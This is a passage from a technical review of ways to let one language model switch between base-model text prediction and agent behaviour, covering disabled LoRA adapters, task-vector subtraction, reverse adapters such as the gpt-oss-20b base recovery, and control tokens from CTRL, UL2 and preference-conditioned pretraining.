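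The term multiplied by β is the penalty. If a token has probability 0.4 with the adapter on and 0.2 with it off, e^(ℓ₀ − ℓ) is 0.5 and the penalty before multiplication is 0.5 + 0.693 − 1 = 0.193. If the probabilities are swapped, the penalty is 2 − 0.693 − 1 = 0.307. If they are equal, it is zero. The average of e^(ℓ₀ − ℓ) over tokens drawn from the agent's distribution is 1, because multiplying each token's agent probability by this factor gives its probability under the reference model, and those probabilities add up to 1. This cancels the −1, so the average penalty is the average of ℓ − ℓ₀, which is the KL divergence.

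Hashmi and colleagues trained the agent over several rounds and carried the same adapter from one to the next without merging it, so the reference remained the original model. If they had merged the adapter after each round, turning it off would have given the previous round's agent, and the penalty would have measured only the change since that round.

For a model with 4 billion parameters at two bytes each, the method saves 8 GB of memory. Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026) use a disabled adapter in the same way for direct preference optimisation in *LARA*, and describe the reference as free. It needs no extra memory, but computing the reference probabilities still takes another pass through the model.

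Prediction mode does not depend on the penalty at all, so it no longer matters that the penalty leaves documents out.

### Whether an adapter can hold agent behaviour

The off state is safe by construction, but the agent in the on state may still be much worse than a fully trained one.

Early evidence was mixed. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on programming or mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text or sets of instructions and answers. They tested programming on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and mathematics on GSM8K, a set of school problems. The table gives the best accuracy of a rank-256 adapter and of full training.

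| Training data | Test | LoRA | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming text | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming instructions | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics instructions | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

LoRA fell behind full training on the large collections of ordinary text but nearly matched it on instructions. Its performance on instructions depended on rank, and a rank-16 adapter reached only 35.8 per cent on programming instructions after four passes through the data. The changes that full training made to the weights had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than common LoRA settings, which casts doubt on the original idea that such changes are naturally low-rank.

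These comparisons measure skills, but an agent also has to hold a conversation and follow many kinds of instructions. Biderman and colleagues ran one test closer to this, using a broad mixture of data that included multi-turn conversations. In that test, even low-rank adapters matched full training in chat quality.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, later examined when LoRA and full training give different results. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training, so using the same rate for both can make LoRA look worse than it is. On instruction and reasoning data, high-rank adapters learned as quickly as full training. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first, then slowed as they ran out of capacity.

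Adapters on the attention layers alone, as in the original LoRA experiments, did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with about the same number of parameters. Training on large batches of examples also lowered performance more with LoRA than with full training, and a higher rank did not help.

When reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched the peak accuracy of full training on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set. In a larger run with Qwen3-8B-Base, adapters of different ranks followed almost the same learning curve as full training, and models trained either way began to check their work and backtrack.

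They explain this by comparing how much information training supplies with how much an adapter can store. A single right-or-wrong reward supplies at most about one bit per attempt. Their MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so its rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, and earlier work they cite found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. Imitation supplies far more information. At roughly one bit per token, 100 million tokens of examples contain up to 100 million bits, which would take 50 million parameters to store. This is an upper limit, since a model that learns the general pattern need not memorise every example.

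The count shows that a low-rank matrix has enough room for the information in the reward, but it does not prove that such a matrix can express the change an agent needs. The experiments provide evidence of that for mathematics. Thinking Machines Lab also warns that the one-bit figure applies to this kind of reinforcement learning. Methods that train an agent to predict its observations may extract much more information from each attempt, so an adapter that must learn an environment model as well as a policy might need a higher rank.

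Both reinforcement-learning setups started from base models, so switching off their adapters would return text predictors. This makes the setups closer to a switch between predictor and agent than most LoRA experiments. With the adapters on, however, the models solve mathematics problems and do not use tools or act in an environment.

*AdvSim2Real* is closer to agent behaviour. After three rounds of training on simulated pages, the agent completed 44.4 per cent of 150 form-filling tasks in a real browser, up from 25.6 per cent. A program checked the submitted forms, so these figures do not depend on a language model's judgement. Much of the gain came from submitting the form more often. The share of attempts with no submission fell from 16.2 to 2.0 per cent. About half of the trained agent's attempts still ended with a wrong value in the form. Hashmi and colleagues report detailed settings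 for only one training run, which used rank 16.

This shows that a small adapter can improve an agent, but not how much of the agent's behaviour the adapter can supply, because the original model was presumably post-trained and already completed about three-quarters of the tasks on simulated pages, according to a language-model judge. Hashmi and colleagues did not train all the model's weights for comparison, and they repeated the tests on the same trained adapter rather than retraining it each time.

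RadixArk's software supports reinforcement learning with adapters on very large models, partly because training all the weights would not fit on the available hardware. But the agent run that RadixArk reports in most detail, which trained GLM-5.2 on command-line coding tasks, updated all the weights. Comparing adapter training with full training on long tasks with tools would be more informative than either kind of run alone.

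A recent survey, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026), is better evidence that LoRA is practical and widespread than that it can turn a base model into a capable agent. It describes LoRA as the standard way to fine-tune large models and reports that LoRA usually reduces performance only slightly. Its main examples are the 2021 results on GPT-3 and on RoBERTa, an older language model. It emphasises mechanisms over scores, explaining that results on different models and datasets are hard to compare fairly.

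The studies that gave LoRA its reputation for reducing forgetting measured the model with the adapter on. In Biderman and colleagues' study, a model trained on programming instructions averaged 50.9 per cent on three tests of common sense and science with a rank-64 adapter, against 41.4 per cent with full training. Training on mathematics with a rank-256 adapter caused nearly as much forgetting as full training. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually caused less loss of language-modelling ability than full training, even when both methods learned the new task equally well, but could cause more at high learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA substantially reduced performance on earlier material, and that adding a penalty on changes to the adapter made the drop roughly 4 percentage points smaller.

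Switching off the adapter removes these losses, so they don't affect prediction mode. They still matter for the agent, which needs the base model's knowledge while it acts. Biderman and colleagues also found that LoRA models wrote a wider range of programs for the same problem than fully fine-tuned models did, closer to the base model's range. An adapter may therefore prevent some of the concentration that post-training causes, even in agent mode.

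### Switching the adapter partly on

An adapter can also work as a dial. Ekin and colleagues tested this with LARA, which places small modules at a few layers of a frozen model. Each module reads the residual stream, the running sum of activations that passes from layer to layer, and adds a low-rank correction to it:

h ← h + γ · (α/r) · W↑W↓ · LN(h)

LN is a normalisation step, W↓ reduces the activations to r numbers, and W↑ expands them again. The scale γ is 1 during training. Setting it to 0 afterwards restores the frozen model exactly, and values between 0 and 1 apply part of the correction.

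The LARA experiments trained on programming data with an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct and measured perplexity on held-out programming data. They were run with modules at six layers and with a single module in the middle of the network.

| Scale γ | Perplexity, six modules | Perplexity, one module |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 2.72 |
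| 3 | 219.37 | 5.51 |

The change between 0 and 1 was smooth but uneven. A scale of 0.5 gave more than 80 per cent of the reduction in log loss. Above 1, the version with six modules soon broke down, probably because each module's excess correction distorted the input to the next, although Ekin and colleagues do not claim to explain this fully.

They describe this dial as something that adapters in weight space, such as LoRA, do not offer, because a LoRA update has a fixed size when the model runs. This is wrong as a claim about the method. An unmerged LoRA layer can compute

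h = W₀x + γ(α/r)B(Ax)

with any value of γ, and again γ = 0 gives the base model and γ = 1 the trained one. The formula already contains a scaling constant. Thinking Machines Lab writes the update as W + γBA, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes α as controlling how much the update contributes. Developers usually leave the constant alone after training, but that is a convention. Even a merged adapter can change strength if software adds or subtracts part of the correction, at the cost of rewriting the weights and rounding them again.

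Ekin and colleagues did not test LoRA at intermediate scales, so their results cannot show that LARA adjusts the model's behaviour more smoothly than LoRA. The two were close at full strength. LARA had a perplexity of 1.70 on the programming data, compared with 1.75 for LoRA, but LoRA did better on general instructions, with 6.74 compared with 7.50. LARA had about 10 per cent more parameters.

It is less clear what a partial setting would mean for prediction and agent behaviour. Suppose the next word in a document is "yes" with probability 0.5 in prediction mode and 0.9 in agent mode. A scale of 0.5 need not give 0.7, because the adapter's correction passes through many nonlinear steps before it affects the probabilities. Getting 0.7 would require running both modes and averaging their probabilities. At any scale above zero, the output is also no longer guaranteed to match the original predictor's.

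LARA's measurements don't show whether an intermediate setting would be useful, and Ekin and colleagues don't claim that they do. They started from an instruct model and varied its adaptation to programming, so the experiment is about a skill. A test of switching between prediction and agent behaviour would start from a base model and plot perplexity on ordinary documents against success at agent tasks as the scale rises. A setting that gained most of the agent's ability for a small loss of prediction might be useful when a task needs both.

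Ekin and colleagues also kept seven LARA adapters on one model, for behaviours such as mathematics, medical text and summarisation. The adapters added 33 MB in total, and the whole system took 3.12 GB, compared with 21.6 GB for seven separate models. A small trained router mixed the adapters for each token. With this mixing, the six fine-tuned behaviours kept 87 to 99 per cent of the performance they had with the right adapter alone, measured by the ratio of perplexities.

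This router always divides its weight among the seven adapters, so it can never select the bare model. To switch between prediction and agent behaviour, it would need an eighth option that applies no correction. The router would have to give that option its full weight, because even a small share for another adapter would change the predictions.

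## Recovering a predictor from a model already trained to act

Many developers train an agent by updating all the model's weights, which leaves no adapter to switch off. Some release only the finished agent, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. How well anyone can recover the predictor depends mostly on whether they can get the base model's weights.

### Subtracting one model from another

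With both sets of weights, it is easy to compute what post-training changed. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the difference a task vector:

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

Here θ₀ stands for all the weights of the base model and θ₁ for those of the post-trained one, which must have the same architecture. Adding a multiple of the vector to the base model gives

θ = θ₀ + λτ

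τ is the agent's weights minus the base model's. Adding λτ to the base model's weights gives the base model when λ = 0 and the agent when λ = 1. If a weight is 0.40 in the base model and 0.46 in the agent, its entry in τ is 0.06, and λ = 0.5 sets the weight to 0.43. Someone who has only the agent loaded can return to the base model by subtracting τ.

Subtracting a task vector just to switch from the agent back to the base model has no advantage over keeping a copy of the base model, which is simpler. The vector has one number for every weight, so it takes as much memory as a second model, and rounding can make the subtraction inexact. Task vectors are more useful when developers scale, combine or compress them.

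Ilharco and colleagues mostly used task vectors to edit skills and styles. In one experiment they trained GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic comments, after which 57 per cent of its output was toxic. They then subtracted a multiple of the task vector from the original model. The toxic share fell to 0.8 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for the original, and perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 16.4 to 16.9. This subtraction does not recover a base model, because it starts from the original weights and moves them away from the toxic model. By the same logic, subtracting too much from an agent would produce a model that avoids agent behaviour, which is different from a good predictor. Training on toxic comments had raised perplexity only to 16.6, so the experiment also provides little evidence about whether subtraction can undo post-training that seriously damaged prediction.

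Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, applied the idea to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, which are a much closer match to predictor and agent. To teach an agent new facts from unlabelled text, they trained the base model further on news articles from 2020, then added the instruction-tuning difference, with both changes at half strength. The table gives results for Llama 3, scored by how much of the reference answer appeared in the reply.

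| Model | Questions on the news | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 33 | 46 |
| Instruct model trained on the articles | 38 | 39 |
| Updated base model plus the difference | 46 | 52 |

The gain on the news questions was smaller for Mistral, and Gemma's score on unrelated questions did not change. The instruction-tuning difference still worked after a modest update to the base model, which eases the worry that such updates will spoil an adapter trained on the old version. A developer who improves the predictor may therefore not have to retrain the agent.

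Fleshman and Van Durme also found that Llama 3 answered questions better when they reduced the instruction-tuning difference and changed nothing else. They take this as a sign that instruction tuning had degraded knowledge from pretraining. The scoring makes this interpretation less certain, because it gives credit for the right answer anywhere in a reply and so favours longer replies. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes choosing λ as a trade-off between skill at the new task and the pretrained model's general abilities. It also warns that weights interact in ways that simple addition does not predict.

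### Compressing the difference

To save memory, the difference has to be compressed into a low-rank adapter. The standard method is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with a size σ. Keeping the r largest pieces gives the best rank-r approximation, already in the form of LoRA's two thin matrices.

*PHLoRA* (2025) converts fully trained models into adapters in this way. It needs the base and post-trained weights but no training data. It handles each chosen matrix on its own, so developers have to store changes to any other parameters, such as those in normalisation layers, separately.

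The usual measure of what survives is the explained variance:

v = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (sum of all σ²)

If a matrix has singular values 3, 2 and 1, their squares are 9, 4 and 1, which sum to 14. A rank-1 approximation keeps 9/14, or 64 per cent, of the variance, and a rank-2 approximation keeps 13/14, or 93 per cent.

Fleshman and Van Durme kept only enough pieces in each layer to explain half the variance. The compressed difference had 19 per cent as many parameters as the full model for Llama 3, 27 per cent for Mistral and 30 per cent for Gemma. For Llama 3 this is about 1.5 billion parameters, more than twice as many as a rank-256 LoRA adapter on all its layers. When the models answered from memory, they scored within three points of their results with the uncompressed difference.

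Question answering evidently still works with a large error in the weights. If half the variance is missing, the error is 71 per cent (√0.5) as large as the difference between the two models. Prediction may be more sensitive to this error, but the *RE-Adapt* experiments did not measure perplexity. More recent work has also concentrated on task scores. *GIFT* (2026), for example, uses *RE-Adapt* and its compressed version as baselines on mathematics and knowledge questions.

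Compressing the difference between the base and agent weights introduces error into whichever model the developer does not store exactly. If they store the base weights and add the compressed difference, only the agent is approximate. If they store the agent's weights and subtract the compressed difference, the predictor is approximate and may retain much of the change that post-training made. A developer who has the base weights and cares about prediction should therefore store them exactly and accept the error in the agent, where ordinary task tests can detect it.

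### Training a reverse adapter

Without the base weights, it is impossible to compute how the agent's weights differ from them. The alternative is to freeze the agent and train a small adapter on ordinary documents with the pretraining loss. Turning this adapter on is meant to restore the predictor, whereas adapters usually turn a predictor into an agent.

Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, recovered base-model behaviour from gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. He had first tried to do so with prompts, without success. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025), he changed his approach after a conversation with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Thinking Machines Lab. The idea was that if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a small low-rank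 update might be enough to bring it back into use.

Morris writes on the Hugging Face page for *gpt-oss-20b-base* that he applied LoRA at rank 16 to the feed-forward layers at positions 7, 15 and 23. The survey *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that the model has 24 layers, so he left 21 of them unadapted. The adapter had 60,162,048 parameters, 0.3 per cent of the model's 21 billion. He trained it on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, for 1,500 steps of 16 sequences each, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Each sequence had at most 8,192 tokens, so training used no more than 197 million tokens. The run took four days on eight Nvidia H200 processors.

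Meta pretrained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 76,000 times as many as Morris's run used. A run that short can teach a model very little about the world, so most of any ability it recovered must already have been in the agent's weights.

Morris released the model with the adapter merged into its weights, so the adapter can't be switched off. The original gpt-oss-20b is also public, and subtracting its weights from the released model's should leave a difference of rank 16 or less in each adapted matrix, apart from rounding. SVD could factor this difference into a removable adapter.

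The sample outputs look like web text. After a question about the capital of France, the model wrote more quiz questions, including one about the president of Peru. It extended a bare web address by adding advertising codes. Given the first line of "Jabberwocky", it reproduced most of the opening verse, then wrote "outgimbling" instead of "outgrabe" and made up the rest. VentureBeat reports that the model reproduced three of the six book excerpts Morris tried.

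Some agent behaviour remained. When Morris formatted a prompt as a conversation between a human and an assistant, the model sometimes still answered like a polite chatbot. This is ambiguous evidence of remaining agent behaviour, because a true base model trained on recent web text would have seen many such conversations and might continue them the same way. With the original chat template, the model could still reason through tasks, though less well.

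Morris says he recovered the base model's distribution "with some error" and does not claim to have recovered its weights. The model card includes samples but no perplexity, benchmark scores or other estimate of the error. Morris planned to repeat the work on instruct models such as Alibaba's Qwen, many of which have public base versions to compare with.

### Base-like text and base-model probabilities

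A model can write like a base model without matching its probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a document three continuations occur 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. The original base model gives them those probabilities, but a recovered model gives them 80, 15 and 5 per cent. The original could have produced any sample from the recovered model, and a reader who looked at a few would find nothing wrong. But the average loss rises from 1.03 to 1.28 nats. If the same thing happened at every token, perplexity would rise from 2.8 to 3.6.

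Perplexity on held-out text can reveal which real documents the model now assigns too little probability, because it measures the probability the model gives to text from other sources. Reading samples cannot reveal this, because it tests only what the model generates.

Memorised passages are not a much better test, because a model mainly needs to rank the right token first at each step to reproduce one. A model can keep this ability after losing the rest of the distribution, as Llama 2 70B largely did in the word-guessing test by Li and colleagues.

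The main evidence against easy recovery is that the same researchers tried to close the perplexity gap with further training and failed. Morris's samples don't contradict this, since a model could produce them and still have the gap. The 2024 result deserves more weight than the samples because it measures probabilities directly.

That comparison does not rule out a good reverse adapter, though. Its base models had also received the extra training, whereas a switch only has to match the original base model. Li and colleagues do not report how long the training ran or at what learning rate, so it may have been too short or poorly tuned. However, if newer post-training does more damage, as Yuan and colleagues' results suggest, recovery may have become harder since 2024.

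Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic that post-training is easy to undo. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that post-trained models tend to return towards the pretraining distribution when trained on something else. However, they measured training loss and the tone or safety of replies, and a model can stop replying politely long before its probabilities become accurate again.

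The compression results make it unlikely that Morris's adapter reversed the original weight changes. In the three models that Fleshman and Van Durme examined, capturing even half of the variance in those changes took far more parameters than a rank-16 adapter on a few layers has. If gpt-oss-20b is similar, the adapter must have produced a different set of weights that behaves like a base model. This is possible in principle because many sets of weights can produce nearly the same probabilities, but a model that behaves like a base model on one kind of text may not do so on another.

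A convincing test would use a model whose base version is public. If L₀ is the loss of the base model on held-out documents, L₁ the loss of the post-trained model and L the loss with the reverse adapter on, the recovered share is

(L₁ − L) / (L₁ − L₀)

Post-training raised Seed-OSS-36B's loss from about 2.61 to 3.20 bits per token. A reverse adapter that lowered the loss to 2.75 would have reversed 76 per cent of that increase.

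The test documents should include kinds of text that the adapter did not train on. Training on web pages can lower the loss on other web pages by teaching the model their style, so the recovered share of the loss could exceed 100 per cent on web pages while court judgments or novels hardly improved. Even if the average loss recovered fully, the model's probabilities could still differ from the original base model's. Computing the KL divergence from the base model to the recovered one at every token would show any remaining differences.

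Outsiders cannot run either comparison on gpt-oss-20b. They can measure how far Morris's adapter lowers the loss on new documents, and compare the resulting loss with that of base models of similar size, in bits per character to allow for different tokenizers. This would show whether the adapter made a useful predictor, but not how close that predictor is to the base model OpenAI started from.

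## Control tokens that select a mode within one set of weights

With control tokens, prediction mode and agent mode share every weight, so there is no adapter that can be removed to recover the original base model. Accurate prediction therefore depends on how strongly training has linked each behaviour to its token.

### The conditional training objective

Conditional training needs texts that developers can sort into kinds. They assign a token c to each kind and write it at the start of every text of that kind. The model then learns to predict the next token as usual, but it always reads the control token first. The loss is

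L = Σ w_c · E[ −log p(x | c) ]

The sum is over the control tokens c, E is the average over texts x that carry token c, and w_c is the share of training given to those texts. At inference, someone chooses c and the model generates text that continues from it.

The average loss for each kind of text has two parts:

E[ −log p(x | c) ] = H(D_c) + KL(D_c, p(· | c))

D_c is the true distribution of texts with the token c. Its entropy H is the uncertainty that no model can remove. The KL divergence is zero only when the model's distribution under c equals D_c. A model with enough capacity can reach zero for every token, because its probabilities under one token don't constrain those under another. The best model therefore reproduces each labelled distribution separately, whatever the shares w_c are, as long as none is zero.

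Suppose a certain question is equally common in ordinary documents and agent data, but an answer follows it 30 per cent of the time in documents and 95 per cent of the time in agent data. A model trained on the combined data without labels should give an answer a probability of 62.5 per cent, which is wrong for both kinds of text. On documents, this error adds an average of 0.31 bits to the model's loss each time the question appears. If a control token labels each kind of text, the model can learn 30 per cent under the document token and 95 per cent under the agent token.

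Real models have limited capacity and training time, so they only approximate this optimum. The shares then matter because they determine which errors count most in training.

### From control codes to mode tokens

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 GB of text sorted by source. Every training sequence began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, books, product reviews or a Reddit forum. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a horror story under one code and a satisfied customer's review under another.

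A few codes selected tasks instead of sources. Given the code for questions, the model correctly named the capital of India, then wrote and answered more questions. It was still continuing text in the style of its training data, so this only distantly resembles agent mode. Keskar and colleagues suggest that adding task data need not harm a general language model, but they support this with sample outputs. They leave open whether such a model could learn harder tasks well and still generate general text.

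They also ran the model in reverse to find the likely source of a text. By Bayes' rule,

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

so if every code is equally likely beforehand, the likeliest source is the one whose code gives the text the highest probability. For a sentence about a landlord suing over unpaid rent, the top result was a legal advice forum. The same calculation could test a switch between prediction and agent behaviour, since ordinary documents should be more probable under the prediction token than under the agent token.

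*UL2* (2022), from Google, used tokens to mark training objectives. Each objective hides part of a text and trains the model to restore it. R marks examples with short hidden spans that total about 15 per cent of the text. X marks examples with long hidden spans or with about half the text hidden. S marks examples that hide everything after a certain point, which is close to ordinary next-token prediction. In one test, an early UL2 model received a single worked example of a task and either one of the three tokens or no token.

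| Token | Summarisation (ROUGE-1) | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 38.3 |
| R | 13.5 | 38.5 |
| S | 11.6 | 38.5 |
| X | 8.9 | 38.7 |

The choice of token hardly affected language understanding, but in summarisation R scored 52 per cent higher than X. (The paper gives 48 per cent, which matches the gap between X and no token.) R did best even though S is closest to ordinary text generation, and using no token worked almost as well as using R.

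The share of training given to each objective also mattered. The paper compares three versions that differed only in how much of their training used S. The summarisation score was 7.3 without S, rose to 11.5 when S made up 17 per cent of training, and was about the same at 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, however, the language-understanding score had fallen from 41.3 to 38.1.

UL2 also reports evidence on whether several modes can share weights without harming prediction. A decoder-only model (the usual design for language models today) with 167 million parameters, trained on the mixture of modes, had a log loss of 2.34 on held-out web text, compared with 2.35 for a model of the same size trained only to predict the next token. But a larger model with a separate encoder did worse with the mixture, with a loss of 2.55 compared with 2.42 when trained on text continuation alone. These comparisons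 do not isolate the effect of the tokens, and because all the modes are forms of text prediction, they provide little evidence about what happens when one mode is trained on rewards.

According to *Birdie* (2024), continued pretraining without UL2's temporary tokens eventually removed them. Updating a switchable model without labelled examples of both modes may therefore weaken the switch.

### Labelling text as good or bad

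In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used two control tokens, one for good text and one for bad. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens each. Their three aims were inoffensive text, text without personal information, and Python code that follows the language's style guide.

An automatic scorer rated every sentence, or every line of code. The researchers put the good token before each one whose score reached a threshold and the bad token before the rest. Labelling at this level worked much better than labelling whole documents. The model trained on all the text, but the researchers generated new text from the good token alone. For ordinary prose, they also blocked both tokens in the output, because the model had learned to predict the labels along with the words.

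In 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Conditional training also gave a better overall trade-off between removing unwanted text and preserving general ability than four other ways of using the scores, including discarding bad documents.

They measured general ability partly by the KL divergence from GPT-3, using text that GPT-3 had written. GPT-3's probabilities are the same in every comparison, so the difference in divergence between two models is the difference in their log loss on that text. This is close to measuring perplexity under a control token, but they used the good token, and a model in that mode should predict an angry forum post poorly. To predict all documents, the model would have to combine its probabilities under both tokens, weighted by how likely the next sentence is to be good or bad.

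Conditional training was slightly more accurate than standard pretraining on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. It did worse on HumanEval's programming problems, and its samples of ordinary text were less varied. The models in these experiments switched between kinds of text, and none had learned to act as an agent.

The control tokens worked best when they were present from the start of training. On personal information, where lower scores are better, conditional training scored 0.0013 when used throughout, 0.0018 when introduced halfway through, and 0.0023 when introduced for the last tenth. Adding the control tokens to an already pretrained model also caused a notable drop in general ability during the first 100 million tokens of further training.

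Korbak and colleagues left 1 per cent of sentences without a token, which slightly reduced the divergence from GPT-3. They suggest that plain text is unfamiliar to a model trained only on sentences with tokens.

The good token did not guarantee good text, because a control token is only one part of the context and the words after it can make unwanted output more likely. When another language model searched for prompts that would produce unwanted output, it found prompts with increasingly bad results over ten rounds, with no clear plateau. Even so, the scores for toxic output and leaked personal information stayed far below those of standard models.

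### The chat template as a partial control token

In most post-trained models, the chat template and its speaker markers are already something like a control token. Lambert notes that every stage of post-training relies on this format. Ordinary documents mostly lack it, so the template seldom appears without assistant behaviour. Conditional training aims to create this kind of association.

It is only half a switch because standard post-training has no matching objective for plain documents, so their share w_c in the notation above is zero.

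Several experiments have compared post-trained models with and without the template:

- *Variety.* *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. With the template, most answers called time a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also came up with a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.
- *Voice.* *As a Language Model* (2026) found that the template switches how a model refers to itself. Adding a particular direction to the model's internal activations produced the same change.
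- *Mathematics.* In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying the template lowered the accuracy of all six models on a sample of 200 problems, each with one worked example in the prompt.
- *Retrieval.* *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) tested whether models could find a fact hidden in a long text. Scores were usually lower with the template, and in one case they fell from at least 99 per cent to 85 per cent.

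The template changes what these models do, and they do some things better without it. But varied metaphors and correct answers are weak evidence of good text prediction. The perplexity studies by Li and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues found that post-trained models were worse at predicting even ordinary documents. Leaving out the template turns off some assistant behaviour but doesn't restore the base model's probabilities.

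*LLM DNA* (2025) uses models' outputs to infer how the models are related. Its method was 1 to 3 per cent more accurate when instruct models received plain prompts, as base models do. The instruct models' output under plain prompts evidently still carries signs of their origins, though this is a much less demanding test than matching their base models' probabilities.

An instruct model can also still predict a conversation inside the chat template. *Magpie* (2024) gives such a model only the tokens that open a user's turn, and the model then writes a question that a user might ask.

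Training a model on text outside its chat template can damage how it behaves in chat. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that teaching instruct models new facts from plain sentences strongly degraded their ability to follow instructions. The researchers then presented each sentence as a user's message, so that the models kept to their chat format. Adding plain documents to an existing agent's training is therefore risky, at least without examples that maintain the agent's behaviour.

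### Training a predict token and an act token

A complete switch would have a predict token and an act token, and training would cover both. The combined loss could be

L = w_p · E[ −log p(x | predict) ] − w_a · J(act)

The first term is the pretraining loss on ordinary documents that begin with the predict token. For attempts that begin with the act token, J(act) is the expected reward minus a KL penalty, as in the reinforcement learning formula in the first section.

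Developers could start from a base model and add the two tokens to its vocabulary. In the training data, documents follow the predict token, and the loss covers every word in them. Records of completed tasks, with instructions, tool calls and results, follow the act token, and the loss covers only what the agent wrote. Once the model can imitate these records, it generates its own attempts at tasks after the act token and receives rewards for them. Training on batches of documents continues throughout, because each reward update changes weights that prediction mode also uses.

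Prediction mode must not be trained with the reward, even if the reward is for correct prediction. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model reasons about a document and then predicts how it continues. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. This may teach a model to name the most likely continuation, but like any reward for right answers alone, it favours always giving that continuation over giving each one as often as it occurs.

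A frozen copy of the base model could help preserve prediction mode. At each position in a document, training would penalise the KL divergence between the base model's probabilities and the trained model's under the predict token. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one would be computed on documents. It would also use the base model's whole distribution at each position, while the ordinary loss uses only the token that came next. The frozen copy would take extra memory only during training.

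The training data for the two modes must also overlap in format. If every agent example contained chat markers and no prediction example did, the model could distinguish the modes by the markers alone and ignore the control tokens. Putting the predict token before a chat transcript would then change very little. The prediction data therefore needs chat transcripts and agent logs, including failed and unfinished ones, and the agent data needs some tasks in plain text.

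Developers could instead leave documents unmarked and add only an act token. Prediction mode would then start training as the base model itself, which avoids the early drop that Korbak and colleagues saw with new tokens. Later reward updates could still damage prediction mode.

No published study appears to have trained a pair of predict and act tokens in this way and measured perplexity under the predict token. CTRL has the most similar design, because it had codes for tasks as well as for ordinary text, and UL2 has the most similar measurements, but neither used rewards.

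The missing experiment would compare the perplexity of held-out documents under the predict token with their perplexity under the act token and under the original base model. If the two tokens gave nearly the same perplexity, either the model would be ignoring them or agent training would have left document prediction largely unchanged. Task scores under each token could help to tell these apart. A further check could follow *The Price of Format* (2025), which tested chat prompts that kept the template's layout but replaced its special tokens with meaningless ones. Replacing the act token in a similar way would show how much of the agent's behaviour depends on the token and how much on the layout around it.

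### Making the effect of a prefix permanent

A prefix can also be the first few words of a response. Unlike a new control token, these words already have a meaning for the model, so they can change its behaviour without further training.

In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues took the first few tokens of a direct answer from an instruct model and placed them at the start of a reasoning model's response. The reasoning model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, is strong at mathematics, but its reasoning tends to lead it away from correct answers to simple factual questions. With the added tokens, its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 18.9 to 20.7 per cent, and its median response length fell from 1,128 to 477 tokens.

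They then developed token-conditioned reinforcement learning (ToCoRL) to make the change last. The model makes several attempts at each factual question. In the main experiment, about half start normally and half start with a borrowed prefix of four answer tokens. A language model scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If only one of four attempts is right, and it had a prefix, its advantage over the group's average is 0.75, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25.

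The update then changes the probability of the whole response, including the prefix, given only the question. A successful attempt therefore makes the prefix more likely, and the model learns to start with it on its own. After training, the model began its responses to factual questions with a direct answer, then tried other candidates until it settled on one.

Training used 10,000 factual questions and 10,000 mathematics problems, with ordinary reinforcement learning for the mathematics. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The second row is for ordinary reinforcement learning on both kinds of question.

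| Model | SimpleQA | AA-Omniscience | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9 | 16.1 | 84.8 | 80.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.6 | 16.7 | 89.5 | 81.4 |
| ToCoRL | 28.3 | 18.6 | 89.0 | 81.5 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the method controls behaviour "without capability degradation". They checked factual recall (SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience) and competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and 2025). They did not measure perplexity or test programming, tool use or general conversation, and they say limited computing power kept them from covering more tasks.

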